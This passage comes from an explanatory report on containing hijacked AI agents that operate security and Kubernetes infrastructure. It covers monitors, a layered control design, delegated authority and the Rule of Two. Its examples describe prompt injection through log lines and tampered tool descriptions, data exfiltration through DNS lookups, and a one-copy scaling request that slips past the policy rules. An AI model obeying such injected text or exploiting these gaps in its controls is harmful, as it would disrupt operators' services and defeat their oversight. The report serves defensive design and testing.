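The base-rate calculation should influence how much the monitor does automatically. With the better detector in that example, fewer than one alarm in ten is real, so revoking keys after every alarm would interrupt about 100 harmless tasks a day to deal with nine or ten injections. An automatic response should be easy to reverse, such as pausing the agent or temporarily removing its permission to make changes. Stronger evidence, such as the agent reading a password file and then trying to upload to an unknown server, justifies revoking the key at once. *Least-Privilege Auditing*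 similarly distinguishes calls that its system blocks from those it only flags for review.

A slow check either delays the agent's action or runs too late to stop it. PromptGuard 2 takes less than 100 milliseconds, so it can run before every action. Vaughan suggests running AlignmentCheck after the action because it takes longer, but then it cannot prevent the action it is judging. AgentSight's reviewing model cannot prevent the action either. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) object that systems with several scanners add significant delay, though they are promoting an alternative. For an agent that takes 60 actions, a one-second check before each would add a minute, which is acceptable in most investigations.

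Waiting for a person can take much longer. A half-hour pause before an agent disconnects a computer infected with ransomware could let the infection spread. The SOC should decide in advance which actions the agent can still take during an alarm. It might let the agent disconnect one workstation if a conventional detector has also flagged it, but require a person's approval to send data outside, delete files or close the alert.

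## A layered design for agents that operate infrastructure

Sandboxes, policy gates, split models and monitors each miss some attacks, so an organisation has good reason to combine them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a combination for agents that read alerts and change live systems on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and keeps the requested number of copies of each one running.

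People and programs change a cluster by sending requests to its API server. An agent with access to the API server can restart a failing service within seconds, and an attacker who controls the agent can shut the service down just as fast.

The paper, published in October 2026 by an independent researcher, reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost. Its case for the design consists of reasoning, four worked examples and sample configuration files.

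### Seven layers around a hijacked agent

Podala Narasimha assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every tool the agent calls and every value it passes. Jing made much the same assumption about the Windows policy gate. The layered design relies on the API server, the machines' kernels, the policy software and the system that issues identities. It does not rely on better models or input filters, though they can make hijacking rarer.

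| Layer | Main controls | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate account for each agent and tool server, with short-lived credentials | Use of the agent to exceed a user's own authority |
| Authorisation | Rules in the API server about who may change what | Forbidden changes, even with a stolen credential |
| Execution isolation | A disposable sandbox for code the agent writes | Attacks on the host machine |
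| Network | A short list of permitted destinations | Uploads of stolen data |
| Tool gateway | A check on every tool call and its values | Harmful use of legitimate tools, and tools that have been tampered with |
| Context, which the paper calls "Data and Secrets" | No passwords in the model's input; separate models for reading and planning | Leaked passwords, and direct contact between hostile text and the planner |
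| Runtime detection | Kernel monitoring, audit logs and a kill switch | Attacks that got past the other layers |

Approvals and budgets apply across all the layers. Podala Narasimha thinks the most likely harm involves no attacker. For example, an agent might keep restarting a service when the real problem is a database. A limit on changes to any one service stops the loop, and the incident goes to a person.

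### Whose authority the agent uses

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised. An agent with broad permissions can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Podala Narasimha's remedy is delegated authority. The gateway exchanges the user's credential for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool server allows only what both may do:

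allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions.

Suppose an engineer is allowed to restart services in payments and billing, and the agent is allowed to restart services in payments and search. When the agent works for her, it can restart services only in payments.

This stops an employee from using the agent to exceed their own permissions. It does little against an injection during a senior engineer's session, since she probably has permission to shut down the service the attacker is targeting. When an automatic alert starts the agent, there is no user to delegate permissions. In the paper's example, the alert has its own identity, so somebody has to decide in advance how much authority it should have.

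The API server then checks each request against Kubernetes roles and an admission policy. Roles specify which operations an account may perform on which kinds of object, but they cannot allow an agent to change the number of copies of a service while forbidding it to set that number to zero. An admission policy can, because it checks the content of the request. The paper's sample policy forbids agents to delete a service, reduce it to zero copies or change the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes itself.

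### Limits on outgoing traffic

The network layer blocks all traffic to and from the agent by default, allowing only outgoing connections to the gateway, the model provider and DNS. The agent has no route to the API server, so it can change the cluster only through the gateway and the tool servers behind it, which hold the credentials. Sandboxes for generated code, which use gVisor or small virtual machines, normally have no outside connection.

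The list has to use hostnames because the IP addresses of cloud services change. Google's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services support hostname rules, but Amazon's built-in network policy does not, so its customers need additional software or a proxy.

Data can still leave by two routes. The model provider receives everything in the agent's context, as Podala Narasimha acknowledges. The sample policy also lets the agent look up any domain name, so an attacker who runs a domain's name server can receive data hidden in lookups for that domain. Allowing lookups only for the few names the agent needs would largely close the second route.

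The gateway also checks the values in each tool call and records a fingerprint of each tool's description when somebody approves the tool. Models read these descriptions to decide how to use a tool, so an attacker can hide instructions in them.

In one of the paper's examples, the description of an outside supplier's tool changes months after approval to include an instruction for the agent to fetch a secret and pass it to the tool. The gateway detects the change and quarantines the tool. Even if it failed to do so, the agent could not read the secret, and the tool could not connect to an arbitrary outside server.

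### A log line that asks for a shutdown

In another example, the attacker controls one program in the payments part of a cluster. The program writes a log line containing an instruction for any agent that reads it to free up capacity by reducing the checkout service to zero copies. A single agent with broad permissions might follow that instruction.

In the layered design, the attack has to get through several steps:

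1. **Context.** A quarantined model with read-only tools reads the log. It passes a summary to the planner, marked as quoted data.
2. **Tool gateway.** If the planner is fooled and requests zero copies, the gateway denies the call.
3. **Authorisation.** If somebody has misconfigured the gateway and it lets the call through, a tool server sends the request to the API server, whose admission policy rejects it.
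4. **Runtime detection.** A cluster of denials raises an alert. The team can then revoke the agent's accounts, which stops it from acting even if its process keeps running.

The identity layer would help investigators trace the request but would not block it, because the account is genuine. Execution isolation and network limits would do little against this attack, which involves no generated code and sends no data out.

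Podala Narasimha counts three independent enforcement points in this example. The first is weaker than the others because the summary can repeat the attacker's instruction, and the planner may follow it despite the quotation marks. CaMeL and FIDES keep such free text away from the planner. If the attacker already controls the planner, as the design assumes, only the gateway and the API server can stop the attack.

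The API server's protection works only if its policy covers the account that sends the request. The sample policy applies only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster, but the tool server that sends the request runs elsewhere under a different account. If an operator copied the sample unchanged and the gateway then failed, the shutdown would go through. The paper later says that the policy should also cover tool servers' accounts, which fixes this problem. However, the paper also allows requests sent in the user's name, and a rule that matches only agents' accounts would miss those too.

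An attacker can get past both rules, even when they are configured correctly, by asking for one copy of the checkout service instead of zero. At a busy shop, a single copy might collapse under the load. The gateway still requires a person to approve such a change in production, so the outcome depends on whether the engineer realises that one copy is too few.

### The Rule of Two

Podala Narasimha also draws on two simple tests for how much power to give one agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker's text can make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Willison recommends avoiding the combination rather than buying a filter, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

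His warning covers only data theft, and an attacker who wants to shut down a service doesn't need to take any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third property to include changes to a system. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

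An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check, unless the agent can start a new session, which clears the attacker's text from its context.

An incident-response agent seems to need all three at once. Suppose an alert reports that a payments server has contacted a suspicious address. The agent has to read logs that contain the attacker's text, consult login records and disconnect the server. One way to divide the work is among three sessions:

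| Session | Properties | Work | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A and C | Looks up the suspicious address on public websites | Receives nothing from inside the company except that address |
| Investigator | A and B | Reads logs and login records | Cannot change systems or contact the outside |
| Responder | B and C | Disconnects the server | Never reads logs, web pages or free-text summaries of them |

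The handover to the responder needs the same care as in a split-model design, because a written summary could give the responder all three properties. Software could instead pass on only an action from a short list and a server name that it has checked against the company's inventory. A person should still approve the action unless trusted evidence also supports it.

Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. The researcher could lose its internet connection and then become the investigator, keeping its context. It must not get the connection back, because its context would then contain both untrusted web pages and private logs.

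Podala Narasimha sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose changes and those that act. In production, an agent can read data and propose changes on its own, but needs approval to restart a service and cannot delete one. The agent proposes changes through a pull request, which a person reviews before it takes effect on the cluster. Such review suits most repairs, but may be too slow when an attacker is still active.

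Meta admits that its rule fits poorly where approval is disruptive or ineffective, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. It also excludes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome. This omission is significant for a SOC because the investigator in the table satisfies the rule but could still give a false verdict. Podala Narasimha concedes the same weakness and writes that "review quality, not infrastructure, is the control."

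### When two layers share a mistake

Adding a second layer greatly reduces the risk only if it stops most of what the first one misses. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 harmful requests on the gateway and the API server separately, and each fails to block 100. If their failures are independent, the API server also fails to block 10% of the 100 requests that get past the gateway, so 10 of the original 1,000, or 1%, get past both.

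Now suppose that 50 of the gateway's misses come from an omission that both sets of rules share. The API server also misses those 50, plus 5 (10%) of the gateway's other 50 misses. So 55 requests, or 5.5%, get past both layers, even though each layer alone misses only 100. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and all 100 get through.

Both sample rules have an omission of this kind, since they forbid only zero copies and so don't block the request for one copy of checkout. A persistent attacker will look for such gaps, so the average over 1,000 requests may understate the risk.

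The gateway and the API server are separate programs, and the API server still checks requests that never went through the gateway. They should therefore be less likely to fail together because of a crash or a stolen credential than because nobody thought to write a rule. Having different people write the two sets of rules might make it less likely that both omit the same rule.

Podala Narasimha recommends keeping shared rules in one repository so that they are the same on every cloud service. This makes them easier to maintain, but one mistaken change could weaken several layers on every service. Keeping separate rules consistent is also hard. For example, the paper's table lets an agent delete a service in a development system with approval, but its sample admission policy forbids agents to delete any service.

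One layer can also weaken another. The paper's runtime monitor kills any process in a sandbox that tries to open a Kubernetes credential. But if the sandbox is a virtual machine, the virtual machine's own kernel opens the file, so a monitor in the host's kernel may not detect it. An operator who moved from containers to virtual machines for stronger isolation could lose this check without noticing.

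### The experiments still to run

Podala Narasimha proposes four experiments:

1. **Attack success.** Build a Kubernetes version of AgentDojo, with injections in logs, tickets, configuration data and tool descriptions. Measure attack success and task completion with no controls, with prompt-based defences alone, with each layer added separately, and with the full design.
2. **Bypass.** For each enforcement point, switch off the layers above it and check that it prevents the harm by itself.
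3. **Overhead.** Measure the delay at the gateway, the wait for a sandbox and the slowdown of code inside it.
4. **Burden on staff.** Count the approvals per incident and how long each takes.

The bypass test would catch the sample policy's failure to cover tool servers, but it would not show that the layers fail independently, because two layers can each stop the test attack and still both miss a different one. To measure independence, a tester would need to publish which attacks each layer misses on its own, then compare the number missed by both with the number expected by chance.

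The proposal does not mention adaptive attacks, which have defeated many earlier defences. An attacker in these experiments should be able to read the rules and try requests the rules do not cover.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance supports much of the design but is more cautious about where to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and checking its authority on every request. It suggests separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. It also says that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

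The five countries' agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this excludes most SOC work, since even reading login records involves sensitive data. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging, saying agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. It advised starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy as confidence grows. A SOC could follow that advice by letting an agent investigate and propose changes before letting it act.

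In the joint guidance, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes. This recommendation deserves more caution because one cover story could fool all the agents if they run on the same model and read the same log. Even different models may share a weakness, as they did in Friendly Fire.

NIST, the US standards institute, published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It still listed the profile as a draft in August 2026, on its page for the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. A SOC agent falls under the first two because it is a defensive tool that itself needs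 protection. NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

The most specific of these documents is the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, an open community that works on software security. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements at three levels. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems and the third for critical infrastructure. OWASP (2026) released a separate Agent Control Standard in September.

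A pre-release version of the AISVS chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires that every access decision be enforced by application code or a policy engine, "never by the AI model itself". If a model writes that a user has permission, the software must ignore the statement and check the user's permissions. The software must also deny an action if either the agent or the user lacks permission for it, which matches Podala Narasimha's delegated authority. OWASP renumbered some requirements before version 1.0, so a buyer who cites one in a contract should specify the version.

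The AISVS rule about access decisions conflicts with some current practice. Claude Code's auto mode lets a model approve commands, and Meta hopes agents will eventually supply some of the approvals its Rule of Two requires. Under AISVS, a model could still block an action or refer it to a person, but its approval could not override a fixed rule that denies access.

A system can follow the rule and still have bad fixed rules. For example, a gateway that lets an agent cut checkout to one copy could satisfy the rule, because ordinary software made the decision.
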